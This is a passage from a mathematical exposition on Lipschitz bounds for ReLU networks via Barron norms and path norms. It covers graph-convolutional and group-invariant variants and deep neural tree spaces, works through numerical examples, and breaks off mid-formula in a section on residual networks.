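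If we shift both neurons to get σ(1 + x) + σ(1 − x), both are active between −1 and 1, where their slopes cancel and the function is constant at 2. The seminorm is still 2. The Lipschitz constant is still 1 because only one neuron is active outside that interval.

### When the bound is exact

The formula also tells us when nothing is lost. Leave out neurons with |a|‖w‖ = 0, which have no slope. The sum of |a|‖w‖ for a finite network then equals its Lipschitz constant on the whole input space exactly when both of these conditions hold:

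- All neurons are active together somewhere, on a region that has an interior.
- A single perturbation direction is the worst one for all the vectors aw at once.

For ℓ2, the second condition means that all the vectors aw point in the same direction. For ℓ∞, where the vectors aw are measured in the ℓ1 norm, it only requires that no input coordinate have a positive entry in one aw and a negative entry in another. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 3) meet the ℓ∞ condition but not the ℓ2 one, because their sum has ℓ1 norm 2 + 3 = 5 but Euclidean norm of about 3.61. An infinite network may only approach equality, for instance if there are always more creases further out in one direction, so that some neuron is still inactive at every point.

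Every increasing convex function on [0, 1] meets both conditions. Its slope never decreases, so we can build it from a constant and increasing neurons that are all active at x = 1. Their weights add up to f′(1), the steepest slope. For x², the seminorm and the Lipschitz constant are both 2.

The norm of a linear function α·x depends on the domain. E and Wojtowytsch show that it lies between ‖α‖ and 2‖α‖. On the whole space, the seminorm is 2‖α‖, just as it is 2 for the function x. On a bounded domain, we can write α·x as a single neuron σ(α·x + c) minus the constant c, with c large enough to kethe neuron active everywhere on the domain. Unlike the full norm, the seminorm does not count constants, so it equals ‖α‖ and the Lipschitz bound is exact.

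### A network with two neurons

Most networks lose something from both sources. Take

f(x) = 2σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂).

The vectors aw are (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Their Euclidean lengths, 2.83 and 1.41, add up to an ℓ2 bound of 4.24. Their ℓ1 norms, 4 and 2, add up to an ℓ∞ bound of 6.

The creases divide the plane into four regions, and we can read the true constants off the gradients.

| Active neurons | Gradient | Size in ℓ2 | Size in ℓ1 |
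|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Only 2σ(x₁ + x₂) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4 |
| Only −σ(x₁ − x₂) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Both | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 4 |

The Lipschitz constant is 3.16 for ℓ2 and 4 for ℓ∞. Both maxima occur where both neurons are active, so the gap between the bound and the constant comes entirely from the directions of the two vectors. For ℓ2, the vectors are at right angles, so their sum has length √(8 + 2) ≈ 3.16 instead of 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24. For ℓ∞, the second coordinates add up to 3, but the first coordinates, 2 and −1, partly cancel to give 1, for a total of 4.

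At the input (1, 0), for example, f equals 1. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 moves the input to (1.1, 0.1), where f equals 1.4. This change of 0.4 is within the bound of 0.6.

The slope of f jumps along each of the two creases, and by the jump formula of E and Wojtowytsch, any choice of neurons that represents f must include some whose own creases lie there. No other choice can therefore give values smaller than 4.24 and 6, so these are the seminorms of f as well as the values for these particular weights.

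We can sometimes improve the bound by restricting it to a ball around one input. A neuron with w·x + b ≤ −r‖w‖ stays inactive throughout the ball of radius r around x, so we can leave it out. At the input (0, 3), x₁ − x₂ is −3, so the second neuron stays inactive under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1.5. The local bound is then 4, which is exact.

### Path norm and layer product

The older bound of Szegedy and colleagues multiplies one factor per layer. For a two-layer network and ℓ∞ perturbations, the factors are the largest ℓ1 norm among the input weights w and the sum of the absolute output weights. The path norm (here without biases) never exceeds their product, because

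|a₁|‖w₁‖₁ + … + |aₘ|‖wₘ‖₁ ≤ (|a₁| + … + |aₘ|) · max ‖wᵢ‖₁.

The layer product treats every neuron as if its input weights were as large as the largest in the layer. Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, prove that the path norm lies between the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant and the layer product, and they use the path norm as a training penalty. They note that the path norm and the product agree only if all the rows of the first weight matrix have the same ℓ1 norm. Neurons with output weight zero are an exception, since they add nothing to either quantity. The theorem also covers networks with several outputs, where the sum of the outputs' path norms bounds the total change across all of them.

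Latorre and colleagues state the theorem for differentiable activations with slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes ReLU. The three-line proof above uses no derivatives, so the result also holds for ReLU. Latorre and colleagues instead start from the gradient. They let each neuron's slope take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others, and they choose a worst-case sign separately for each pair of an input and a neuron. Their bound therefore allows combinations of active neurons that no input produces.

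For ℓ2, the first layer's factor is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The second layer's factor is the Euclidean length of the output weight vector. In the two-neuron example, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and stretches every vector by √2. The output weights 2 and −1 have length √5. The product, √10 ≈ 3.16, equals the true constant, while the path norm is 4.24.

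However, rescaling a neuron can change these products without changing the function. If we multiply the second neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, one product grows about ninefold and the other about sevenfold.

| Bound for f | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 3.16 | 4 |
| Path norm | 4.24 | 6 |
| Layer product, weights as given | 3.16 | 6 |
| Layer product, second neuron rescaled | 28.3 | 42 |

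So for ℓ2, either bound can be smaller, even for the same function. Which one is smaller depends largely on how evenly the weights are spread over the two layers. Suppose we rescale every neuron until |a| = ‖w‖, which also minimizes the weight decay penalty, and call the path norm P. The squared output weights then add up to P, so the second layer's factor is √P. The squared entries of W also add up to P, and a spectral norm is at most the square root of that sum, so the first layer's factor is at most √P. The product is therefore at most P. In the example, the product is 3.46.

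For an ℓ2 adversary, the layer product of a balanced network is thus at least as tight a bound as the path norm, though it is still a property of the weights rather than of the function. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the path norm is the better bound. It equals the smallest layer product that any rescaling can reach, which we get by giving every row of W the same ℓ1 norm.

### Finite networks share the bound

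A trained network is finite, so we would like the bound for a Barron function f to carry over to the finite networks that approximate it. A small root-mean-square error does not guarantee this. On [0, 1], a hat of height 1 and half-width 0.0001 is within 0.008 of the zero function in root-mean-square error, but its slope reaches 10,000. An approximating network could contain such spikes, which an adversary could exploit.

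We can rule them out by choosing a network with a small path norm. E and Wojtowytsch choose approximating networks with path norms of at most 2‖f‖, as E and colleagues did on the cube. By the theorem, these networks all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2‖f‖, regardless of how many neurons they have.

The factor 2 can come from picking neurons at random, since the average path norm in a sample may exceed its expected value, ‖f‖. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. That average therefore exceeds 2‖f‖ with probability at most ½, and the sample's squared error exceeds three times its expected value with probability at most ⅓. These probabilities sum to less than 1, so at least one sample satisfies both bounds.

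As before, the factor 2 disappears if all the neurons in the distribution have the same path norm. Wojtowytsch uses this to prove a version with the seminorm. Up to an added constant, the approximating network has m neurons, each with |a| = ‖w‖ = √([f]/m). The products |a|‖w‖ add up to [f], so the network has the same Lipschitz bound as f.

This version also has a smaller error bound. The bound of E and Wojtowytsch contains the average squared length of the inputs, which is 784 if the inputs have 784 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Wojtowytsch's bound uses only the average squared size of the inputs along the direction where that average is largest, which is 1 in this case.

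### Limits keep the bound

The bound also holds for limits of finite networks. Suppose the networks f₁, f₂, … all have path norms of at most Q and converge to a function f at every input. For any x and y, |fₘ(x) − fₘ(y)| is at most Q‖x − y‖ for every m, so the limit |f(x) − f(y)| is also at most Q‖x − y‖.

E and Wojtowytsch show that, on a bounded set of inputs, any sequence of networks with path norms of at most Q has a subsequence that converges to a function in the Barron space, so we do not have to assume convergence. We can write each network as a signed measure on the sphere of normalized neurons, with total variation at most Q. The sphere is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of these measures converges, in the sense that the integral of every continuous function against them converges. For a fixed input x, a neuron's output σ(w·x + b) is a continuous function of its weights,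 so the networks' outputs converge too. The limiting measure has total variation at most Q, so the limiting function's Barron norm is at most Q.

The slopes of the networks need not converge even when the networks converge uniformly. For example, the function max(0, 1/m − |x|) is a hat of height 1/m with slopes of ±1, and a network of three neurons with path norm 4 + 2/m computes it. As m grows, the hats converge to the zero function, which has Lipschitz constant 0, although every hat has Lipschitz constant 1.

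## Convolutional neurons and the norm placed on their filters

So far, every neuron has had its own input weights. In a convolutional network, many neurons share a filter, a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position of the input. If we bound these neurons one at a time and add the results, we ignore the fact that they all respond to the same perturbation. Chung and Sun (2026), in *Barron Space for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, define a Barron space whose basic unit is a group of neurons with a common filter. The resulting Lipschitz bound depends on the norm we place on the filter, and a poor choice can cancel the entire improvement from grouping.

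### Signals and filters on a graph

A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some of them, and a graph signal assigns a number to each vertex. The vertices could be weather stations, with edges between nearby stations and temperatures as the signal. An image is a signal on a grid of pixels. A signal x on N vertices is a vector of N numbers.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix S that replaces the value at each vertex by the sum of its differences from the neighbouring values. On the path graph, with three vertices in a row, this gives

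Sx = (x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁ − x₃, x₃ − x₂).

S multiplies the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) by 0, 1 and 3 respectively, which are its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues act as frequencies, since patterns with larger eigenvalues vary more between neighbours. Once we have scaled the patterns to length 1, the graph Fourier transform of x lists how much of each pattern x contains. The transform preserves Euclidean length because the patterns are at right angles to each other.

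To convolve x with a filter b, we multiply their Fourier transforms entry by entry and transform back. The result is written b∗x. Each entry of b's transform is the gain that the filter applies to one pattern. Equivalently, the filter is a polynomial h in the matrix S, and its gain for a pattern with eigenvalue λ is h(λ). For example, h(λ) = 1 − λ/3 has gains 1, ⅔ and 0 on the path graph, and

b∗x = ((2x₁ + x₂)/3, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, (x₂ + 2x₃)/3).

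This filter smooths the signal. At each vertex, a polynomial of degree k uses only the values from vertices at most k edges away, much like the small filters in image networks.

Chung and Sun assume that no two patterns have the same eigenvalue, because a polynomial in S gives patterns with the same eigenvalue the same gain. They also allow several commuting matrices in place of S. For an image, we can use one Laplacian along the rows and another along the columns, so that each pattern has its own pair of eigenvalues.

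### The norm of a convolutional neuron

A convolutional neuron is the function

a·σ(b∗x + c),

where a and c are vectors with one entry per vertex, and σ acts on each entry separately. (In this section, b is the filter and c holds the biases.) Written out, it is a sum of N ordinary neurons, one at each vertex, with output weights a₁, …, a_N and biases c₁, …, c_N. Their input weights are the rows of the matrix that carries out the convolution.

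The graph Barron space contains the functions

f(x) = ∫ a·σ(b∗x + c) dρ(a, b, c),

where ρ is a probability distribution over convolutional neurons, and its norm is

‖f‖ = inf ∫ ‖a‖∗ (‖b‖_co + ‖c‖) dρ(a, b, c).

As before, the infimum runs over all distributions that represent f. We measure c in the same norm ‖·‖ as the input signals and a in its dual norm ‖·‖∗. We measure the filter b in a convolution norm ‖·‖_co, which we can choose freely, subject to two conditions that serve different purposes.

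The boundedness condition is ‖b∗x‖ ≤ ‖b‖_co for every x in the domain. It limits the output of a single neuron:

|a·σ(b∗x + c)| ≤ ‖a‖∗ ‖σ(b∗x + c)‖ ≤ ‖a‖∗ ‖b∗x + c‖ ≤ ‖a‖∗ (‖b‖_co + ‖c‖).

Averaging over neurons and taking the infimum gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖. The middle step requires a norm that σ never increases. All ℓp norms have this property, but some other norms do not. For example, the vector (1, −1) has size 0.2 in the norm |x₁ + x₂| + 0.1|x₁ − x₂|, but σ maps it to (1, 0), which has size 1.1.

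Boundedness alone gives no useful limit on sensitivity. It implies that ‖b∗(x − x′)‖ is at most 2‖b‖_co, and this limit does not shrink as x′ approaches x. Chung and Sun therefore add a Lipschitz condition,

‖b∗(x − x′)‖ ≤ D₁ ‖b‖_co ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the domain,

with a constant D₁ that is the same for all filters. Some such constant always exists, because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, but it can be very large.

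### The Lipschitz bound

With both conditions in place, Chung and Sun prove that the Lipschitz constant of f is at most

D₁ · Lip(σ) · ‖f‖,

where Lip(σ) is the Lipschitz constant of ReLU acting on whole signals. It is 1 for every ℓp norm, since ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers and here it treats each coordinate separately.

The proof has the same three steps as the one for ordinary neurons, with vectors in place of numbers. For any distribution ρ that represents f,

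|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ∫ ‖a‖∗ ‖σ(b∗x + c) − σ(b∗x′ + c)‖ dρ

≤ Lip(σ) ∫ ‖a‖∗ ‖b∗(x − x′)‖ dρ

≤ D₁ Lip(σ) ‖x − x′‖ ∫ ‖a‖∗ ‖b‖_co dρ.

The first line uses the triangle inequality and the definition of the dual norm. In the second line, the biases cancel and only b∗(x − x′) remains because convolution is linear. The third line is the Lipschitz condition. The last integral is at most the average of ‖a‖∗(‖b‖_co + ‖c‖), and the infimum over ρ of that average is ‖f‖.

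Chung and Sun start from a distribution that attains the infimum, rescaled so that ‖a‖∗ = 1 and ‖b‖_co + ‖c‖ = 1 for every neuron. The proof above works without such a distribution. It also shows that the biases are irrelevant here too, so we can replace ‖f‖ in the bound with the infimum of the average of ‖a‖∗‖b‖_co. This infimum is the counterpart of the Barron seminorm, which *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses to bound the Lipschitz constant for ordinary neurons.

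### The constant for a scaled operator norm

The most direct way to measure a filter is its operator norm ‖b‖_op, the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. This may violate the boundedness condition if the domain contains signals of size greater than 1. Chung and Sun therefore take a number D₃ such that ‖x‖ ≤ D₃ throughout the domain, and set

‖b‖_co = D₃ ‖b‖_op.

Boundedness then holds, since ‖b∗x‖ ≤ ‖b‖_op‖x‖ ≤ D₃‖b‖_op. For the Lipschitz condition, the definitions give

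‖b∗(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖b‖_op ‖x − x′‖ = (1/D₃) ‖b‖_co ‖x − x′‖,

so D₁ = 1/D₃. The 2023 preprint of the paper has D₁ = D₃ instead, and so does the journal version of 2026. This appears to be a slip. It does not affect the paper's main example, where the signals have values between −1 and 1 and the norm is ℓ∞. There D₃ = 1, and the two formulas agree.

On other domains the difference matters. MNIST digits have Euclidean length up to 28, so D₃ = 28 for ℓ2. The correct Lipschitz bound is ‖f‖/28, while the printed constant gives 28‖f‖, which is valid but 784 times as large as necessary. If D₃ is less than 1, the printed constant gives a false bound. One example is f(x) = max(0, x) for a single input between −½ and ½. Since D₃ = ½ and the filter has operator norm 1, ‖f‖ is at most ½, and it is at least ½ because f reaches that value. The printed constant gives a Lipschitz bound of ½ × ½ = ¼, but f has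 slope 1. The correct constant, D₁ = 2, gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is exact.

With the correct constant, the filter's contribution to the Lipschitz bound does not depend on how large the input signals are, because D₁‖b‖_co = ‖b‖_op.

### Three norms for one filter

A convolution norm only has to be an upper bound on the filter's effect, so we can use a substitute that is easier to compute than the operator norm. Chung and Sun discuss two substitutes. One is the Euclidean length of b, and the other is the sum of the absolute values of the polynomial's coefficients, each multiplied by the matching power of ‖S‖, the operator norm of the Laplacian.

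For the smoothing filter 1 − λ/3 on the path graph, we can compare all three in the ℓ2 norm, with inputs of length at most 1:

| Norm of the filter | Value | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm: the largest gain in absolute value | 1 | The eigenvalues of S, once for the whole graph, then N gains per filter |
| ℓ2 norm of b: the root of the sum of squared gains | √(1 + 4/9) ≈ 1.20 | N squares, if b or its gains are stored |
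| Coefficient norm | 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 2 | The k + 1 coefficients and one bound on ‖S‖ |

Finding all the eigenvalues of a general N × N matrix takes on the order of N³ operations, which is feasible for thousands of vertices but not for millions. The coefficient norm avoids this computation. For an ordinary Laplacian, ‖S‖ is at most twice the largest number of edges at any vertex.

Each of these norms satisfies the Lipschitz condition with D₁ = 1, so a norm larger than the operator norm gives a correspondingly larger bound. The convolutional neuron with this filter, no biases and a = (1, 1, 1)/√3 has gradient (1, 1, 1)/√3, which has length 1, wherever all three entries of b∗x are positive. The operator norm gives a bound of 1, which is exact, while the other two norms give 1.20 and 2.

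These gaps can grow with N and with the degree of the polynomial. The filter that leaves every signal unchanged has N gains of 1, so its operator norm is 1 and the ℓ2 norm of b is √N. The coefficient norm is also 1 for that filter, but it can exceed the operator norm when the terms of the polynomial cancel, as 1 and −λ/3 do at λ = 3. If λmax is the largest eigenvalue and we apply the smoothing filter 1 − λ/λmax k times, the operator norm remains 1, but the coefficient norm of the expanded polynomial is 2ᵏ, or 1,024 for k = 10. We can sometimes avoid this by expanding the polynomial in a different matrix. The repeated filter is the kth power of I − S/λmax, where I is the identity matrix, so its coefficient norm in that matrix is 1 for every k.

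Under the ℓ∞ norm, the operator norm is the largest ℓ1 norm among the rows of the convolution matrix, which is again 1 for the smoothing filter on the path. The Laplacian's operator norm is 4, set by its middle row, so the coefficient norm rises to 1 + 4/3 ≈ 2.33. For the ℓ2 norm of b, Chung and Sun need an extra factor that depends on the Fourier patterns and can be as large as N. On this path it is 3, which gives a bound of about 3.6.

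### What the grouping gains

Suppose a signal has N = 10,000 coordinates and f adds up their positive parts:

f(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + … + σ(x_N).

This function is a single convolutional neuron in which every entry of a is 1, the filter leaves the signal unchanged, and the biases are zero. In ℓ2, a has length √10,000 = 100 and the filter has operator norm 1, so the Lipschitz bound is 100. The bound is exact because the gradient is (1, 1, …, 1), which has norm 100, wherever all coordinates are positive.

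If we treat the same function as 10,000 ordinary neurons, each contributes |a|‖w‖ = 1, and the bound is 10,000. As with the two-neuron network, the creases of f mean that no other choice of ordinary neurons gives a smaller bound, so the ordinary Barron seminorm of f is a hundred times its Lipschitz constant.

The ordinary bound is so large because it uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each neuron. A perturbation of length 1 can move any single coordinate by 1, but it can move all 10,000 by only 0.01 each. The operator norm bounds the combined effect of one perturbation on all the neurons in the group.

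We get this gain only if we measure the filter by something close to its operator norm. If we use the ℓ2 norm of b in the example, the filter has norm 100 instead of 1, and the bound is back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. The ℓ2 norm of b is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the convolution matrix, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖a‖₂‖b‖₂ is never smaller than the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the individual neurons. For the smoothing filter with a = (1, 1, 1)/√3, that sum is about 1.19, just below the 1.20 that the ℓ2 norm of b gives.

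For ℓ∞ perturbations, grouping never gives a smaller bound than the path norm. The bound for a convolutional neuron is then the ℓ1 norm of a times the largest ℓ1 norm among the filter's rows, which is the layer product of the previous section. In the example, this bound, the path norm and the true Lipschitz constant all equal 10,000, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 can move all the coordinates by 1.

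Grouping can also make an ℓ2 bound worse. On the path graph, σ(x₁ − x₃) is a single ordinary neuron, and its bound of √2 ≈ 1.41 is exact. A filter that computes x₁ − x₃ at the first vertex must have gains 0, 2 and 0, so its operator norm is 2. The norm is larger than √2 because the filter also computes x₃ − x₁ at the third vertex, which the output doesn't use.

### Which functions have a finite norm

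Since a convolutional neuron is a sum of ordinary ones, every function in the graph Barron space also lies in the ordinary Barron space. Chung and Sun believe the converse fails. Whether it fails depends on which filters we allow.

If we allow all filters, and the graph has a vertex where none of the Fourier patterns is zero, a construction in the same paper shows that the two spaces contain the same functions, though the norms may differ. On the path graph, the two end vertices meet this condition, but the middle vertex does not, because the pattern (1, 0, −1) is zero there. At a vertex that meets the condition, we can choose the gains so that the filter's output is any weighted sum w·x, and then set a to zero at all other vertices. This turns each ordinary neuron into a convolutional one and increases its contribution to the norm by at most a fixed factor that depends on the graph. The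 factor can be large if some pattern is nearly zero at the chosen vertex.

Restricting the filters to low degree does exclude functions. Chung and Sun argue that filters of degree at most k cannot approximate the product of the values at two vertices more than k steps apart. Their argument works if the distance is more than 2k, since no neuron then reads both values. At shorter distances, a vertex in between may read both. The ends of the three-vertex path are two steps apart, but the degree-1 filter 2 − λ produces x₁ + x₃ at the middle vertex, and

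x₁x₃ = ½ ((x₁ + x₃)² − x₁² − x₃²).

Each square on the right is an integral of ReLU neurons, so this product does lie in the space for k = 1.

Convolution through the graph Fourier transform cannot represent some filters used in image networks, because it always gives a symmetric matrix, in which vertex i influences vertex j as much as j influences i. For example, a filter that detects edges by computing xₙ₊₁ − xₙ is not symmetric. Chung and Sun sketch a second version of the space, in which the filter can be replaced by any matrix H that connects only vertices within k steps of each other. Matrices that repeat the same weights at every position are a special case. H has between N and N² free entries, whereas a filter b has at most N. The three-line proof uses only the linearity of the filter and the Lipschitz condition, so it also works with Hx in place of b∗x.

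### From a Lipschitz bound to uniform approximation

A network of M randomly sampled convolutional neurons can approximate f, just as with ordinary neurons. Chung and Sun obtain an average squared error of at most (1 + δ)‖f‖²/M for any δ > 0, regardless of the size of the graph. They use the Lipschitz bound to control the error at every input at once, not only on average.

The proof uses a cover of the domain by balls of radius ε and M neurons drawn independently at random from a distribution in which each has size ‖f‖. At the centre of each ball, the neurons' outputs lie between −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, and their mean is the value of f there. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of the M outputs differs from f at that centre by more than ε‖f‖ with probability at most 2exp(−Mε²/2). If the number of balls times this bound is less than 1, some choice of M neurons has an average within ε‖f‖ of f at every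 centre.

It remains to deal with the inputs between the centres. Each input is within ε of some centre. Between the two, f changes by at most D₁ Lip(σ) ε‖f‖, and so does the network, whose path norm is also at most ‖f‖. The error at any input in the domain is therefore at most

(2D₁ Lip(σ) + 1) ε ‖f‖.

The condition requires many neurons because covering a high-dimensional domain takes many balls. For signals with N values between −1 and 1, the paper's estimate is at most (1 + 2/ε)ᴺ balls in the ℓ∞ norm. With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the condition requires about 6.1 million convolutional neurons for an error of 0.3‖f‖. If at most 10 of the 10,000 values are nonzero, fewer balls are needed, and the requirement drops to about 22,000 neurons.

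These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Chung and Sun trained small networks on a graph of 32 weather stations around Brest in France, where meeting the same condition with ε = 0.1 takes about 19,600 convolutional neurons. One task was to learn a quadratic function of the signal from 100 random examples, with filters of degree 5. When training was short, adding neurons generally reduced both the average and the largest error. After longer training, more neurons did not help and sometimes increased the error, which they attribute to overfitting. They measured only approximation error in these experiments, so the results do not show how close the networks' Lipschitz constants come to the bound.

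### Functions that ignore shifts and other symmetries

Convolution is useful for images partly because an object keeps its label when it moves. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions*, study Barron functions with exact symmetries of this kind. They take a finite group G of transformations, such as all shifts of an image that wraps around at its borders, and consider functions with f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G. To approximate them, they average each ordinary neuron over the group:

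(1/|G|) Σ a σ(w·gx + b), summed over all g in G.

|G| is the number of transformations, and b is again a single bias. For ReLU, Yang and Zhu prove that m averaged neurons can reach a squared error of at most 3δ‖f‖²/m, where δ is at most 1. Without averaging, the same bound holds with δ = 1.

The factor δ compares the neurons' mean squared output after averaging with that before. It can be as small as about 1/|G|, for instance when each neuron responds to only one of the |G| versions of an input and the neurons are spread evenly over the versions. If a neuron responds equally to all versions, averaging changes nothing and δ is about 1. For 28 × 28 images there are 784 shifts, so in the best case 100 averaged neurons have the same error bound as 78,400 ordinary ones. Each averaged neuron still requires 784 evaluations of ReLU, so averaging reduces the number of weights to learn but not the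 computation.

Yang and Zhu leave equivariant maps, whose output moves along with the input, to future work. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) studies how fast the approximation error falls for both invariant and equivariant networks.

Neither result concerns sensitivity, but we can work out how averaging affects the Lipschitz bound. Shifts only reorder the coordinates of w, so they preserve its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and averaging does not increase the path norm. The true Lipschitz constant can fall much more than the path norm. Averaging the neuron σ(x₁) over all cyclic shifts of 10,000 coordinates gives the sum of positive parts from above, divided by 10,000. Its path norm is still 1, but its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 0.01. Treating this function as a single convolutional neuron and using the operator norm gives a bound of exactly 0.01. The averaging does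 not reduce sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations here, since the Lipschitz constant is 1 both before and after.

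## Networks with more than one hidden layer

Every network so far has applied ReLU once, to linear functions of the input. A deeper network applies it again to the results. *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) extends the Barron space by repeating its construction once per layer. The Lipschitz bound holds at any depth without an extra factor, but the approximation and learning guarantees weaken as layers are added.

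### Functions inside the ReLU

A Barron function is a weighted integral of neurons σ(w·x + b) with normalized weights. We can replace the linear function w·x + b with a function g from any suitable space X of Lipschitz functions on a closed, bounded set of inputs:

f(x) = ∫ σ(g(x)) dμ(g).

Here μ is a signed measure on the unit ball of X, the set of functions g in X with norm at most 1. As before, the norm of f is the smallest total variation among the measures that represent it. E and Wojtowytsch call the resulting space the generalized Barron space modelled on X.

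If X contains only the functions w·x + b, the construction gives the ordinary Barron space. If X is the Barron space, it gives a space for networks with two hidden layers, and each further repetition adds a layer. E and Wojtowytsch call the space after L rounds a neural tree space, because each neuron has its own copies of the neurons below it. Any finite network can be rewritten as such a tree with the same path norm.

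Repeating the construction adds no functions if X already contains every Lipschitz function. The new space is then the same as X, and the two norms differ by at most a factor of two.

### The constant through the layers

Suppose every function g in the unit ball of X has Lipschitz constant at most C. The proof for one hidden layer still works with g(x) in place of w·x + b. The values σ(g(x)) and σ(g(y)) differ by at most C‖x − y‖, so f(x) and f(y) differ by at most C‖x − y‖ times the total variation of μ. The norm of f is the infimum of this total variation over all measures μ that represent f, so every function in the unit ball of the new space also has Lipschitz constant at most C.

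The induction starts with the functions w·x + b, whose norm is ‖w‖₁ + |b|. If this is at most 1, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so C = 1 at the start and after every round. Writing ‖f‖_L for the norm in the space with L hidden layers, we get

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖_L ‖x − y‖∞

for every L. For perturbations measured in another norm, we only have to change the norm on w in the first layer to its dual.

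Adding hidden layers can raise the norm of a function f, but it at most doubles the norm, however many layers we add. This is because f = σ(f) − σ(−f), where σ is the ReLU, and further ReLUs leave the nonnegative functions σ(f) and σ(−f) unchanged. Extra layers can also lower the norm. The product of two Barron functions often lies outside the Barron space, but it always has a finite norm with two hidden layers. A round bump has a finite norm in both spaces, but two hidden layers can represent it with a smaller norm.

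### Adding up the paths

A path through a network starts at an input coordinate, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. We get the path norm of a deep network by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path and adding up the products. E and Wojtowytsch also count paths that start at biases. They call the resulting sum the "path-norm proxy" and prove that it is at least ‖f‖_L.

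The path norm's bound on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant also follows directly from the gradient. The partial derivative of the output with respect to an input coordinate is the sum of the signed weight products along the paths from that coordinate whose neurons are all active. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is therefore at most the sum of the absolute weight products over all paths, which is the path norm. Biases only affect which paths are active, so we can leave them out.

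Take a three-layer network with two inputs and two neurons in each hidden layer:

h₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂),

F(x) = σ(2h₁ − h₂) + 3σ(h₂).

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) computes the path norm without listing the paths. It replaces all weights with their absolute values and runs a single forward pass on an input of ones. Here the first hidden layer gives 2 and 2, the second gives 2·2 + 2 = 6 and 2, and the output is 6 + 3·2 = 12.

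F is steepest where 2h₁ − h₂ is negative and h₂ is positive. There F equals 3(x₁ − x₂), and its gradient (3, −3) has ℓ1 norm 6. The path norm is twice as large because it also includes the paths through the inactive neuron.

The largest ℓ1 row norms are 2 for the first matrix, 3 for the second and 4 for the output weights, so the ℓ∞ layer product is 24. For ℓ2, the table uses spectral norms in the layer product and the Euclidean length of each first-layer weight vector in the path norm.

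| Bound for F | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 6 | 4.24 |
| Path norm | 12 | 8.49 |
| Layer product, weights as given | 24 | 10.2 |
| Layer product, 3σ(h₂) rewritten as σ(3h₂) | 12 | 6.51 |
| Layer product, σ(2h₁ − h₂) rewritten as 0.1σ(20h₁ − 10h₂) | 186 | 94.9 |

The rewriting in the last two rows changes neither F nor its path norm. Gonon and colleagues prove that the ℓ∞ layer product is never smaller than the path norm and that a suitable rescaling makes them equal. As with one hidden layer, the ℓ2 layer product can be smaller than the path norm.

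Rescaling can also tighten the ℓ2 layer product of a trained network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) reports a product of 26.78 for a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. A 31-second search over rescalings reduced it to 21.94. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, took almost five minutes and gave a bound of 17.88.

### What depth costs

A function in a neural tree space can again be approximated by finite networks. E and Wojtowytsch construct one with m neurons in the last hidden layer, m² in the layer before it, and so on down to mᴸ in the first. If all inputs have size at most R, the root-mean-square error is at most

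L(2 + R)‖f‖_L / √m.

The path norm of this network is at most ‖f‖_L, so it has the same Lipschitz bound as f.

The error bound does not depend directly on the number of inputs, but the network has on the order of m²ᴸ⁻¹ weights. Halving the error bound requires making m four times as large, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 with one hidden layer, 64 with two and 1,024 with three. E and Wojtowytsch call this a "curse of depth" and leave open whether a better rate is possible. Many of these weights are zero, and a tree that omits them needs only on the order of mᴸ weights.

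Their complexity bound also grows with depth. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well its members can match random ±1 labels on a sample, on average. For functions with ‖f‖_L ≤ 1 and N inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, it is at most

2ᴸ √(2 log(2d + 2)/N).

With 784 pixels and 60,000 images, this is about 0.03 for one hidden layer and 0.5 for five. The factor 2ᴸ comes from the proof, which loses a factor of 2 at each layer, and may not be necessary.

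As with one hidden layer, the set of functions with ‖f‖_L ≤ Q is compact, meaning that any sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a function whose norm is also at most Q.

A small Lipschitz constant does not imply a small norm, even in a very deep network. E and Wojtowytsch show that for some function on [0, 1]ᵈ with Lipschitz constant 1, the error of the best approximation with norm at most t cannot fall faster than about t^(−2/(d−2)), whatever the depth. For d = 784, the exponent is −1/391, and at that rate halving the error would multiply the norm by 2³⁹¹.

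### Residual networks as flows

A residual network adds a small correction to its current state at each step. E and colleagues study networks with n blocks, each of which updates a state vector z by

z ← z + (1/n) U σ(Wz),

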